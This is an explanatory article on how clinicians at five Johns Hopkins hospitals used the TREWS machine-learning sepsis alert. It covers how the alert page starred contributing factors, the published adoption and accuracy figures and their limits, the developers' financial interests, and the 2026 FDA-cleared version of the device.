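# How clinicians used contributing factors in the Johns Hopkins TREWS sepsis alerts

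## Sepsis and the alert system at five Johns Hopkins hospitals

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five Johns Hopkins Health System hospitals in Maryland and Washington, D.C., introduced it in their electronic health records between late 2017 and spring 2019. TREWS issues an alert when a patient's estimated risk of sepsis passes the hospital's threshold. Clinicians who open the alert see a page in the patient's chart that lists measurements behind the estimate and stars the most important ones. On that page, a provider (a physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner) can record an evaluation by confirming that the patient has sepsis or dismissing the alert.

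Most of the evidence on how this worked comes from three studies that overlapping teams at Johns Hopkins published in journals in 2022. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, a July 2021 preprint of one of these studies, measured how often providers entered evaluations, which circumstances were associated with an evaluation, and how soon an antibiotic order followed. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at one of the five hospitals. The third study followed patients and compared in-hospital deaths according to whether a provider had confirmed the alert within three hours.

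The preprint calls entering an evaluation "adoption", which can be misleading. A provider could confirm an alert without reading any of the starred measurements, or read them all and still treat the patient as planned. Evidence that providers answered alerts is therefore not evidence that they used the listed factors, and neither kind of evidence shows whether patients did better.

### Why sepsis is hard to catch

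Sepsis starts with an infection, often in the lungs, urinary tract or abdomen. Much of the harm comes from the body's response, which spreads beyond the infected site and damages organs. Blood pressure falls, the kidneys stop clearing waste, or the lungs take up too little oxygen. The international task force whose criteria Seymour, Liu and colleagues tested on hospital records used the term sepsis only when the body's disordered response to an infection impairs the organs badly enough to threaten life. In septic shock, the most severe form, blood pressure drops dangerously low. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

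Clinicians try to give antibiotics early because the drugs attack the infection that drives sepsis. The current international guidance, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), recommends antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour of recognition, for patients in shock and for those who probably or definitely have sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, the guidelines suggest a quick investigation first, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern remains.

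The effect of each hour's delay is less certain than the urgency of the advice implies. A news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota, repeats the familiar figure that an hour's delay can cut survival by 8% (*FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*). But the guideline panel graded the certainty of the evidence behind all of these time limits as very low. Studies of timing mostly compare patients who were treated sooner with patients who were treated later, and these groups differ in other ways too.

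Sepsis is hard to recognize. CIDRAP notes that fever and a fast heartbeat, two of the classic signs, are common in many other conditions. The SCCM panel advises clinicians not to rule sepsis in or out on any single laboratory test. Even researchers with the complete chart disagree about who has sepsis. *Unsupervised clustering for sepsis identification in large-scale patient data*, a study of patients in Canadian intensive care units, starts from the premise that sepsis "lacks a true reference standard" and that different ways of finding cases produce widely different rates. Missing sepsis and diagnosing it wrongly can both harm patients. A patient without an infection gains nothing from antibiotics and may lose time while the real cause goes untreated. The panel suggests withholding antibiotics when infection is unlikely.

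### The pop-up alert that TREWS replaced

Hospitals had automated the search for sepsis before machine learning arrived, usually with a fixed rule. At the hospital in the interview study, the old alert belonged to Epic, the commercial health-record software, and it worked as a checklist. The first part consisted of the criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), a set of signs of inflammation throughout the body. *Objective sepsis surveillance using electronic clinical data* gives the usual cut-offs:

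- a temperature above 38.3 °C or below 36 °C
- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute
- a breathing rate above 20 breaths a minute
- a white blood cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per microliter

The second part of the checklist listed signs of organ dysfunction, such as a systolic blood pressure below 90. These came from SEP-1, the measure that the federal agency for Medicare and Medicaid uses to judge hospitals' sepsis care. Two SIRS criteria plus one sign of organ dysfunction triggered a pop-up on the clinician's screen. The design was common. *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department* (Nguyen, Mwakalindile and colleagues, 2014) describes nearly the same rule at a university emergency department with 64,000 visits a year.

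Such a rule does not distinguish between causes, so a patient without an infection can meet it. For example, a patient with a broken hip might have a heart rate of 105 beats a minute and a breathing rate of 22 breaths a minute because of pain, and a systolic blood pressure that has dropped to 88 mmHg because of blood loss.

The staff whom Henry and colleagues interviewed mostly criticized the old pop-up alert, and all of them preferred TREWS. They remembered the pop-up as usually wrong and said it came back for the same patient after the diagnosis was clear. One physician called it "irritating" and complained that it prompted providers to reorder a lactate test (lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) every time they opened the chart, even after they had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. These memories can't be checked against the old alerts, because the hospital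 kept no log of them and switched the pop-up off when TREWS arrived. But researchers at other hospitals found that fewer than 20% of patients who set off similar rules had sepsis, which is consistent with the staff's memory that the pop-up was usually wrong.

### From the record to the icon

TREWS grew out of TREWScore, a risk score for septic shock that Henry, Hager, Pronovost and Saria published in 2015. TREWS covers sepsis as a whole, and its developers trained it on five years of records from three hospitals.

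TREWS calculates a patient's risk score in real time from data the hospital already collects. According to the adoption preprint by Henry and colleagues, the model uses laboratory results, vital signs, clinicians' notes, past procedures, clinical history and medications. The developers excluded antibiotics. An antibiotic order often means that a clinician already suspects infection, so a model that used these orders could appear accurate by reflecting that suspicion.

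TREWS issues an alert when a patient's score crosses a threshold. The team set this threshold separately for each hospital, aiming for a sensitivity of 80%, which means the alert would catch 80% of true sepsis cases. For example, if a hospital's past records contained 1,000 patients with sepsis, the team would run the model on those records and adjust the threshold until 800 of those patients would have drawn an alert. The model and its parameters were the same at every hospital.

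Fixing sensitivity at 80% sets no limit on the number of false alerts, and it means accepting that about one sepsis case in five will not trigger an alert. A lower threshold would catch some of the 200 missed patients, but it would also flag more people who do not have sepsis.

A high score alone did not trigger an alert, at least at the interview hospital. Clinicians there had told the developers they wanted something they could verify at the bedside, so the developers delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Henry and colleagues think this delay probably helped staff to trust and accept TREWS, since a physician warned about a patient who still looks well has nothing to examine. But organ dysfunction is part of the definition of sepsis, so by the time of the alert the patient was already showing some of the damage that early treatment is meant to prevent.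 In this form, TREWS was closer to a tool for recognizing sepsis promptly than to one for predicting it. The interview study describes the delay only for the version at that hospital, and the adoption preprint does not mention it for the other four.

TREWS showed each alert as an icon in the clinician's patient list, without a pop-up or pager message. The clinician could click the icon to open the alert page or keep working in the record without touching it. The developers chose this design to avoid interruptions and alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alerts that come too often. But a provider who seldom looked at the patient list could easily miss the icon, and the software did not require a response.

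### Different patients, missing measurements and look-alike conditions

Sepsis does not look the same in everyone. One patient runs a high fever; another, older and frailer, may turn cold and confused. A single formula for all of them would fit most of them badly. Henry and colleagues write that the TREWS model finds several forms of sepsis (they call them phenotypes) in the data by itself, without a physician defining them in advance. For tuning the model to the patient's context, the adoption preprint cites a technique from 1994 called a hierarchical mixture of experts. In its simplest form, such a model contains several smaller models, each suited to a certain kind of patient, and blends their answers:

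risk = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here p₁ is the risk according to the first small model, p₂ the risk according to the second, and so on. The weights w add up to 1 and depend on the patient. If a patient resembles the first group much more than the second, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the two small models give risks of 30% and 10%, the blended risk is 26%. For a patient with the opposite weights it would be 14%. (The figures are an illustration. Neither study prints the model's actual equations.)

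Missing data pose a different problem. Nurses may take a pulse every hour, while a laboratory may measure lactate once a day or never. A crude program fills the gap with the last value or an average and treats it as a real measurement. The method that the preprint cites for TREWS, by Soleimani, Hensman and Saria, treats the measurements as points on a continuous curve. The curve's current value becomes more uncertain as time passes since the last measurement, and the method includes that uncertainty in the risk estimate. A related check suppresses alerts based on predictions that the model has little basis to make for that patient.

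Some conditions look like sepsis in the medical record. Chronic kidney disease, for example, keeps creatinine, a waste product in the blood, permanently high, so a program that treats every high creatinine as new kidney failure will flag these patients at every visit. TREWS accounts for such conditions, which its developers call confounding comorbidities, and so raises fewer false alerts. According to the interview study, the model also learns from providers' behavior over time to improve later predictions for a patient. This addresses one of the complaints about the pop-up, which kept returning after a provider had ruled out sepsis.

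### Five hospitals and 31,591 alerts

Each hospital introduced the system in the same three stages. First, educators met with clinicians while the model ran in the background, and the technical team monitored how many alerts it would have raised. Next, a subset of users tried the system. Finally, the team switched it on in the emergency department and all inpatient units. The adoption preprint includes only alerts from the third stage, up to March 31, 2020.

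| Hospital | Type | Start of study data | Months of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard County General Hospital | Community | April 1, 2018 | 24 |
| Suburban Hospital | Community | October 1, 2018 | 18 |
| Bayview Medical Center | Academic | February 1, 2019 | 14 |
| Johns Hopkins Hospital | Academic | April 1, 2019 | 12 |
| Sibley Memorial Hospital | Community | May 1, 2019 | 11 |

The "two-year period" in the preprint's abstract therefore applies only to Howard County General, and two of the other four hospitals contributed a year or less of data. Henry and colleagues do not name the hospital where they held their interviews. They describe it as a community hospital that had used TREWS in its emergency department since November 2017 and in its inpatient units since March 2018, and only Howard County General fits that description.

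Over these months TREWS screened 469,419 encounters, each a single emergency department visit or admission, so the same person can appear more than once. It raised an alert in 31,591 of them (6.7%), an average of about 13 a day per hospital. The researchers later applied fixed rules to the records and classified 9,805 encounters as sepsis. TREWS had flagged 8,033 of these retrospective sepsis cases and missed 1,772, so its sensitivity in use was 82%, close to the team's target of 80%.

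Precision is the share of alerts that are right. Measured against the retrospective cases, 8,033 of 31,591 alerts were right, a precision of 25%. The other three-quarters were for patients who, by the rules, did not have sepsis. But only 2.1% of encounters counted as sepsis, so random alerts would have been right about one time in fifty.

Henry and colleagues give a more favorable figure in the preprint, where they call precision high because providers confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated. This is higher than the retrospective figure of 25% largely because providers confirmed sepsis in some 5,300 patients whom the rules later left out. Both the providers and the rules can be wrong, but the choice between them affects every comparison with other systems. The interview study compares the 38% with a figure of under 20% for rule-based alerts elsewhere; on the retrospective count, the advantage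 shrinks to a few percentage points. Henry and colleagues also quote a precision of 2.4% for one of the most widely deployed sepsis warning systems, but that figure counts alerts as correct only if they came within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis, a restriction not applied to the TREWS figures.

### How the researchers decided who had sepsis

The researchers used automatic rules, rather than manual review, to check 469,419 charts for sepsis. Henry, Hager and colleagues (2019) had built these rules in *Comparison of Automated Sepsis Identification Methods and Electronic Health Record-based Sepsis Phenotyping* by adapting a toolkit from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The rules look for acute organ dysfunction within 48 hours of indications that clinicians suspected an infection. They discount organ dysfunction that a patient's existing illnesses could explain.

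In the 2019 study, physicians reviewed a sample of the cases identified by the rules and agreed that 79% had sepsis. If the same rate held in the TREWS hospitals, physicians would not have agreed that the patient had sepsis in about 2,000 of the 9,805 retrospective cases. Most of the reviewed cases without a physician's agreement did have a billing code for sepsis or four or more days of antibiotics, and 99% of all reviewed cases met at least one of these three criteria.

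Henry and colleagues found that the new rules matched hospitals' billing codes for sepsis better than the competing definitions did. With each method set to catch about 91% of the billed cases, 32% of the encounters identified by the new rules had a sepsis code, compared with 12% for the SEP-1 definition and 7% for Sepsis-3, the task force's definition. Billing codes are an unreliable guide to who had sepsis, so these results rank the methods without proving any of them accurate.

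A deeper problem is that the rules detect suspicion of infection partly from clinicians' orders, which an alert may itself prompt. *Objective sepsis surveillance using electronic clinical data* sets out a definition from the same family, which requires an order for a blood culture and a course of new antibiotics that in most circumstances must last at least four days. Suppose TREWS flags a patient and an unsure physician sends cultures and starts antibiotics. The record now shows suspected infection alongside organ dysfunction, so the encounter may be counted as a case of sepsis that TREWS caught. A patient with sepsis whom TREWS did not flag and no clinician suspected has no such orders, and so is not counted as a miss. Both effects would raise the measured sensitivity. The preprint does not estimate how large they are.

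The 82% also doesn't show whether clinicians or the system noticed the sepsis first. At the University of Michigan, Kamran and colleagues examined 3,766 hospital stays with sepsis and found that in 85% of them clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. They then tested Epic's own sepsis model, on a scale where 1 means it ranks patients perfectly and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. The model scored 0.62 on predictions made before the criteria were met, but only 0.47 when the researchers kept just the predictions made before the first of those orders. Much of the model's apparent predictive ability had come from data that reflected what clinicians already suspected, a problem the researchers call label leakage.

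TREWS is a different model, and leaving out antibiotics removes one source of such leakage. Others remain, since a laboratory result exists only because somebody ordered the test. The preprint gives a sense of scale. Its analysis of whether alerts affected treatment was limited to sepsis patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert, received antibiotics within the next 24 hours, and were in an emergency department bed or an inpatient unit when the alert came. Of the 8,033 flagged cases, 3,775 (47%) qualified.

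### Risk ratios, intervals and confounding

The preprint reports most of its findings about providers as risk ratios. A risk ratio is the rate of an event in one group divided by its rate in another, so 1 means no difference. One analysis covered 2,463 patients with sepsis who had received a long course of antibiotics and whose alert had a "timely" evaluation, meaning that a provider evaluated it within three hours. Providers dismissed 712 of these alerts. They dismissed alerts 1.27 times as often for patients who also had a diagnosis of heart attack, stroke or acute respiratory failure as for other patients.

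That figure has a 95% confidence interval of 1.14 to 1.42. The interval indicates how far chance alone might have moved the result. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. An interval entirely above or below 1, as this one is, usually means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Confounding, as well as chance, could explain the link between a second diagnosis and dismissed alerts. Confounding occurs when a third factor, related to both the supposed cause and the outcome, distorts the link between them. (The "confounding comorbidities" in the TREWS model are a narrower idea, illnesses that look like sepsis in the data.) Here the third factor could be severity, because patients with a heart attack or respiratory failure may also be sicker in general, and providers dismissed alerts more often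 on sicker patients. When Henry and colleagues adjusted for severity, age, time of day and the other factors on their list, the ratio fell from 1.27 to 1.11, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.32. That interval includes 1, so the data no longer show a clear link. Adjustment can account only for factors that the researchers recorded, and they reported having no information on providers' backgrounds or attitudes to such tools.

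### The authors' financial interest

Suchi Saria, a senior author of both the preprint and the interview study, founded Bayesian Health, the New York company that sells the system. She is its chief executive and a Johns Hopkins faculty member, according to NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*. According to the preprint's disclosure statement, she also holds equity in the company, and a license agreement entitles her, Katharine Henry and Johns Hopkins University to a share of revenue. The university, which also owns equity, reviewed and approved the arrangement under its own conflict-of-interest policies.

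The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device on April 30, finding it substantially equivalent to devices already on the market. Medical Device Network describes the device as part of the TREWS platform. The cleared version may differ from the one clinicians saw in the three studies. On September 2, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for the device.

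## What the alert page showed and how factors were starred

Clicking the TREWS icon opened a page inside the patient's chart. In the interview study, Henry and colleagues describe three sections on this page: nursing assessment, provider evaluation and treatment management. The content changed with the patient's status and the viewer's role. Every user could see all three sections but could take only the actions their role allowed. For example, a nurse could read the treatment section, but only a provider could place orders there.

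A nurse could screen an alert first and pass it to a provider if they found signs of a new or worsening infection or a change in the patient's mental state. This bedside check can add information that the model lacks, such as new confusion that nobody has recorded yet. In the provider section, a provider could confirm, dismiss or pause the alert.

The treatment section showed the status of the patient's sepsis treatments and let the provider order others. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Early-Warning Algorithm Targeting Sepsis Deployed at Johns Hopkins* (2019) mentions blood cultures and antibiotics as steps the system prompted. In the same article, Katharine Henry says it has long been difficult to make sure that each sepsis patient gets every intervention within the first three hours.

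### The estimated probabilities of sepsis and death

The page also displayed the estimated probabilities that the patient had sepsis and that the patient would die. Henry and colleagues mention these estimates in the adoption preprint but not in the interview study. The preprint refers to "factors leading to why the alert was generated" but doesn't mention stars. The same team wrote both papers about the same system, so the five hospitals probably had much the same display. But the details of the starring method come only from the interview study, which describes the page at one hospital.

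A probability is useful to a clinician only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 40% of patients given a 40% chance of sepsis turn out to have it. The preprint does not report calibration. A physician at one of these hospitals could see which of two patients had the higher estimate, but had no published basis for taking either number literally.

### The factor display and the organ-dysfunction list

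The page's contributing-factor display, a list of measurements and stars, gave each measurement's name and value to help explain the individual alert, and it also saved some searching. In Popular Science's *Sepsis sneaks up on thousands Americans every year*, Suchi Saria, Bayesian Health's chief executive, estimates that a provider would need 20 to 40 minutes to go through the same data by hand.

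A separate part of the page listed signs of organ dysfunction, and a provider could remove any sign that had a cause other than sepsis. At the interview hospital, TREWS delayed each alert until a sign of organ dysfunction appeared, so a new alert would normally have listed at least one.

The same measurement could appear in both the factor display and the organ-dysfunction list. Suppose a patient with long-standing kidney disease has a creatinine of 3.1 mg/dL, well above normal. The factor display might include this value because the model used it, and the organ-dysfunction list might include it because it suggests kidney failure. A provider who knew that the creatinine had been at that level for years could remove it from the organ-dysfunction list, recording a clinical judgment about why it was high. The factor display required no such judgment because it showed the inputs to a calculation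 the model had already made.

If a provider edited the organ-dysfunction list, that would be good evidence of careful work on the alert, but it would not show that the provider had looked at any of the stars.

### How TREWS chose the stars

The starring method works by substitution. The software takes one of the patient's measurements, replaces its value with the population mean, leaves every other value alone and calculates the risk again. The more the predicted risk changes, the more important the measurement. As a formula:

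Iⱼ = | r(x₁, …, xⱼ, …, xₙ) − r(x₁, …, mⱼ, …, xₙ) |

Here Iⱼ is the importance of factor j, r is the model's risk estimate, x₁ to xₙ are the patient's values, and mⱼ is the population mean for factor j. The vertical bars mean that increases and decreases in risk of the same size count equally. The software then ranked the factors by importance and starred those at the top.

Take an invented patient whose predicted risk is 0.42, with four measurements on the list:

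| Measurement | Patient's value | Population mean | Risk after replacement | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 94 | 126 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Temperature (°C) | 38.4 | 36.9 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | 98 | 86 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

If the page stars two factors, it stars lactate and blood pressure. The provider sees the four names, four patient values and two stars, but none of the other figures in the table. The two stars look the same, even though lactate changes the risk almost twice as much as blood pressure does. Henry and colleagues state that users saw no numeric ranking, but they do not say how many factors were starred for each patient.

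Because the stars depend on rank, clinicians also can't tell from them how much the top factors matter in absolute terms. Another patient might reach a risk of 0.42 because thirty measurements are each slightly abnormal, and replacing any one of them might change the risk by 0.01 or less. Under the published description, the top few would still get stars, and the page would look much like the one for the patient with the high lactate.

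Which factors get starred also depends on the population used to calculate the mean, which the interview study does not specify. Clinicians tend to order a lactate test when they are already worried, so the mean among tested patients is likely to be higher than it would be among all patients. Replacing a lactate of 2.4 with a mean of 2.2 changes little, but if the mean were 1.2, the same result could be starred. For a yes-or-no item, such as whether the patient has diabetes, the mean is a fraction that no real patient could have.

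### When one abnormal value can stand in for another

Replacing measurements one at a time can hide the most important ones. Suppose a second invented patient has a systolic blood pressure of 84, a lactate of 4.5 and a predicted risk of 0.60, and either the blood pressure or the lactate alone is enough to keep the predicted risk high.

| Replaced with the population mean | Risk after replacement | Size of change |
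|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Breathing rate | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Lactate | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Blood pressure and lactate together | 0.22 | 0.38 |

When the software replaces only the low blood pressure or only the high lactate, the risk changes little because the other value keeps it high. If the page starred two factors, it would therefore mark temperature and breathing rate, although blood pressure and lactate together account for far more of the risk. A physician might reasonably wonder why the page starred a fever when the patient seems to be going into shock.

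Based on the last row, one remedy is to replace related measurements as a group. The method in the interview study handles one value at a time. It is unknown how often it left out an important pair in practice, because that depends on how the model combined its inputs, and Henry and colleagues did not report any check of the stars. But the risk is realistic because many signs of sepsis get worse together.

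Because of the same overlap, replacing a very low systolic pressure with an average one, while leaving the other blood pressure readings very low, describes a patient who could hardly exist. The model's training data contains few if any such patients, so its estimate, and therefore the importance score, may be unreliable.

### Stars for reassuring values

Because the ranking ignores the direction of the change, a measurement that lowers the patient's risk can in principle be starred. If the first patient's systolic blood pressure were 150, and the other values were bad enough to keep the risk at 0.42, replacing 150 with the mean of 126 might raise the risk to 0.52. That change of 0.10 would rank second, behind lactate, so the page would star the blood pressure.

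Showing values next to the stars helps physicians interpret them. A physician who sees a starred systolic blood pressure of 150 is unlikely to mistake it for a sign of shock. A starred value is easier to misread when the measurement is less familiar or can be worrying in either direction. A plus or minus sign beside each star would show whether the value raised or lowered the estimated risk. Henry and colleagues describe only a star, and they do not mention any step that kept reassuring values from getting one.

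### Stars, causes and treatments

A star marks a value that made a large difference to the model's estimate, but it does not identify a cause or a treatment. When a high lactate is starred, a physician still has to consider blood loss, a recent seizure and other explanations besides infection.

Reading a star as advice is just as risky. The model used patients' medications, and a drug can strongly predict sepsis simply because doctors prescribe it to very sick people. If such a drug got a star, stopping it would lower the number on the page without making the patient any safer, and it might do harm. The formula describes only how the prediction changes when an input changes, so it can't be used to work out how a clinician's changes would affect the patient.

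The stars are also weak evidence that TREWS is a simple or transparent model, because the substitution method requires only running the model again with one value changed. The starred inputs show a clinician which values the estimate is sensitive to, but not how the model calculates it. Popular Science presents TREWS as a simpler, explainable algorithm, in contrast to Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system from Duke University whose workings the article calls unexplainable. But Duke's engineers could star the inputs to their neural network in the same way, with the same limits.

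### The version the FDA cleared in 2026

The Bayesian Health device that the FDA cleared on April 30, 2026 also displays factors with its alerts. The FDA judged it equivalent to Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore under the 510(k) procedure. The application took almost 14 months, from March 6, 2025, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database.

Most of what is public about the device comes from a ten-page summary that the FDA (2026) released with its clearance letter. The company, Bayesian Health, wrote the summary.

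| | TREWS in the Johns Hopkins studies | Device cleared in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Laboratory results, vital signs, notes, procedures, clinical history, and medications other than antibiotics | 115 items, including laboratory results, vital signs, existing illnesses, the complaint on arrival, procedures, medications and consult orders |
| Output | An icon, with probabilities of sepsis and death on the alert page | A "Sepsis Risk High" flag |
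| Explanation | Measurements and their values, with stars for the most important | A summary of clinical factors "potentially contributing" to the flag |

The word "potentially" describes the starring method more accurately than the preprint's "factors leading to why the alert was generated", because an important factor can go unstarred and a reassuring one can be starred. Saria made a stronger claim in Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor*, saying that the system will "transparently summarize why this patient was caught". The FDA summary does not explain how the software picks the factors. The software may still replace values with population means, or Bayesian Health may have changed the method since the interviews.

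Two of the inputs could cause label leakage, the problem University of Michigan researchers found in Epic's model. The FDA summary lists medications without stating whether they include antibiotics, which the TREWS developers left out. It also lists consult orders, which are requests for a specialist's opinion. An order for an infectious disease consult can be a sign that the patient's doctor already suspects infection. If the factor summary showed that order as a reason for the flag, the doctor would see their own suspicion presented as evidence.

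According to its official indications for use, the device is an aid to detecting sepsis, or predicting it within 24 hours, in adults in emergency departments and hospitals. The indications include a warning that the flag "should not be used as the sole basis" for deciding whether a patient has sepsis or is at risk of it. The company has not validated the device in children, in labor and maternity units, in patients who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, or in trauma patients who are not yet stable.

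### How the cleared device performed

The validation study covered 7,732 encounters with 7,298 patients at four US hospitals. A computer program first excluded encounters that showed no signs of infection and sepsis-related organ damage. Physicians reviewed the rest without seeing the program's result, decided which patients had sepsis and estimated when it began. They also checked a sample of the excluded encounters. This standard is stronger than the automatic rules in the Johns Hopkins adoption study because physicians made the final decision in every doubtful case.

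The physicians found sepsis in 233 encounters (3%). The device flagged 185 of them within 24 hours of onset (79.4%, 95% confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%). It missed the target the company had set in advance, which required the lower end of that interval to be above 80%. It did not flag 89.5% of patients without sepsis (6,715 of 7,499), which met the matching target for that group.

The summary reports the missed target and bases the finding of equivalence on the "totality of device performance", which includes the accuracy of individual flags. Of the 1,895 flags the device raised, 221 (11.7%) came within the 24-hour window in a patient with sepsis. Some of the other flags were for patients who had sepsis at a different time, so counting all the others as false alarms would be slightly too harsh. The share of correct flags is higher when counted by encounter. The device flagged 784 encounters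 without sepsis and 185 with sepsis inside the window, so about 19% of those encounters were flagged correctly.

These numbers are hard to compare with ImmunoScore's. ImmunoScore uses 22 measurements to make a single prediction, and only for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Sepsis is more common in that group, so a positive result is more likely to be right. The Bayesian Health device monitors every adult patient throughout the stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The summary cites this difference to explain why the device's flags still count as equivalent despite their lower accuracy.

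In the adoption preprint, Henry and colleagues quote a precision of 2.4% for a widely used competitor. The 11.7% is a fairer figure to compare with this than the 38% of evaluated alerts that providers confirmed, because the 11.7% and the 2.4% both have a 24-hour limit. The comparison is still rough because the hospitals and the definitions of sepsis differ, but it suggests that TREWS has a real advantage, though a much smaller one than the 38% implies.

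These figures don't show that the device gives early warning, because a flag counted as correct even if it came up to 24 hours after sepsis began. CIDRAP reports that the system flags sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it, but the FDA summary doesn't compare flag times with when clinicians first suspected sepsis. The company found no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or ethnicity, but with only 233 sepsis cases divided among the groups, the study could have missed a sizable difference.

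### Testing the software and its users

The company tested the model on imperfect data by slightly changing input values, to simulate measurement error, and by removing inputs at different rates. According to the summary, the device performed as intended, but the test results are not included. They would matter for the factors too, because if a small error in one reading can reorder the ranking, two nearly identical patients could have different factors on the page.

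The FDA can approve a plan in advance that lets a company make specified changes to its software without a new application, but the agency's database entry for this device shows no such plan. A significant change to the model could require another submission. Bayesian Health does have a plan to monitor the device's performance after sale and tell users about it. The summary does not cover whether the cleared device learns from providers' responses, as TREWS does according to the interview study.

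The company put the interface through human factors validation, which tests whether the intended users can understand a device and carry out its critical tasks safely. The summary states in one sentence that the validation showed the device is safe and effective for its intended users. It does not give the number of participants, the tasks or the error rates. It also does not report whether anyone asked the participants to interpret the factor summary, or whether a clinician who saw "potentially contributing" beside a lactate result took it to mean that the lactate had raised the estimate, that it explained the illness or that it needed treatment.

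## How clinicians confirmed, dismissed or paused an alert

A provider answering a TREWS alert had to judge whether the patient had sepsis at that moment. They could confirm the alert, dismiss it, or pause it until they knew more. They could also close the page without answering.

### One patient, four possible endings

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman comes to the emergency department feeling weak. Her systolic blood pressure is 96. An hour later, the laboratory reports a lactate of 2.9 and a creatinine of 2.3, both above normal, and the TREWS icon appears next to her name in the patient list.

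A nurse who saw the icon and found at the bedside that the patient was newly confused could pass the alert to a physician, since new confusion is one of the grounds for escalation that Henry and colleagues give in the adoption preprint. In the interview study by Henry and colleagues, a nurse described trying to get such patients "in front of a provider a little bit quicker" and starting some of the work in triage. Only a provider could enter the evaluation, so the adoption figures leave out the nurses' part. The preprint also does not report how many alerts nurses screened or escalated.

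A physician opens an alert page where lactate and blood pressure have stars and creatinine is on the organ-dysfunction list. The physician then examines the patient and responds to the alert based on what they find.

If her side is tender over one kidney and her urine is cloudy, the physician confirms the alert and names the urinary tract as the suspected source of infection. Suppose instead that she has no sign of infection, she took a double dose of her blood pressure tablets and a new sleeping pill last night, and old records show a creatinine of about 2.3 for years. The physician then dismisses the alert by recording that she has no new or worsening infection, reviewing the organ-dysfunction list and removing the creatinine from it. If the examination is inconclusive, the physician can pause the alert until the urine test comes back.

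In the fourth ending, the physician is sure from the examination that the patient has sepsis, closes the page, and orders blood cultures and antibiotics from the usual ordering screen. The patient gets the same treatment as after a confirmation, but her alert counts as unevaluated in the researchers' data. Henry and colleagues defined an evaluation as a confirmation or a dismissal, so a pause that nobody followed up would not count either. They do not report how often providers paused alerts.

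The contributing factors could have helped at several points. The nurse might have seen the high lactate and gone to the bedside sooner. The physician might have repeated the starred blood pressure measurement, since a badly fitted cuff can give a false reading, and might have looked for another explanation for the lactate before dismissing the alert. But the starred factors could not identify the source of infection needed to confirm the alert, because a high lactate does not show whether an infection is in the lungs or the urinary tract. Dismissing the alert required a review of the organ-dysfunction list, not the contributing factors. Neither study reports how often providers read the starred factors before responding.

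### Evaluating, agreeing and treating

Henry and colleagues distinguish three levels of response to an alert. The provider first chooses whether to evaluate the patient and enter the result, then judges whether the alert is correct, and finally treats the patient. A provider's response at one level does not determine the response at the others.

The first level combines two actions, examining the patient and entering an answer, though a provider can do either without the other. Henry and colleagues suggest that on busy shifts some providers may have thought it quicker to dismiss an alert than to evaluate it and complete the documentation. A dismissal entered for that reason would still count as adoption.

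In 712 cases, a provider dismissed a timely alert on a sepsis patient and someone still gave the patient antibiotics within 24 hours after the alert. None of these patients had an antibiotic order before the alert, and all went on to have a long course of antibiotics (at least four days, or until the patient died in the hospital, went to hospice or moved to another acute care facility). These cases suggest that treatment is less closely tied to what the provider believes about the alert and the diagnosis than the researchers claim when they write that it "will necessarily reflect" those beliefs.

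The preprint does not explain these cases. A test result may have changed the provider's mind, or a colleague may have taken over and disagreed. Some providers may have been treating an infection they did not consider severe enough to be sepsis. Henry and colleagues also say that a provider might dismiss an alert to avoid part of the treatment. Confirmation was linked to a standard package of sepsis care that includes large volumes of fluid, which can be dangerous for a patient with heart failure or kidney disease. A provider who dismissed an alert for this reason might still have agreed with the diagnosis.

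### How many alerts providers answered, and how quickly

Providers eventually evaluated 28,243 of the 31,591 alerts, or 89%. They evaluated 53% within one hour and 73% within three. Henry and colleagues report these figures as running totals, and subtracting each total from the next shows what happened in each period:

| Time from alert to evaluation | Alerts evaluated | Running share of all alerts | Share confirmed | Share confirmed among retrospective sepsis cases |
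|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | 16,768 | 53% | 37% | 73% |
| 1 to 3 hours | 6,214 | 73% | 39% | 72% |
| 3 to 6 hours | 2,038 | 79% | 37% | 68% |
| More than 6 hours | 3,223 | 89% | 41% | 63% |

Among patients who had sepsis by the retrospective rules, providers confirmed 73% of the alerts they answered in the first hour but only 63% of those they answered after six hours. The preprint describes the confirmation rate as nearly constant over time, which is true of the running totals but not of these separate groups. The group answered after six hours included more than 1,100 sepsis cases, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps more of the late answers involved difficult cases, or came from providers who doubted the alert from the start and saw little reason to hurry.

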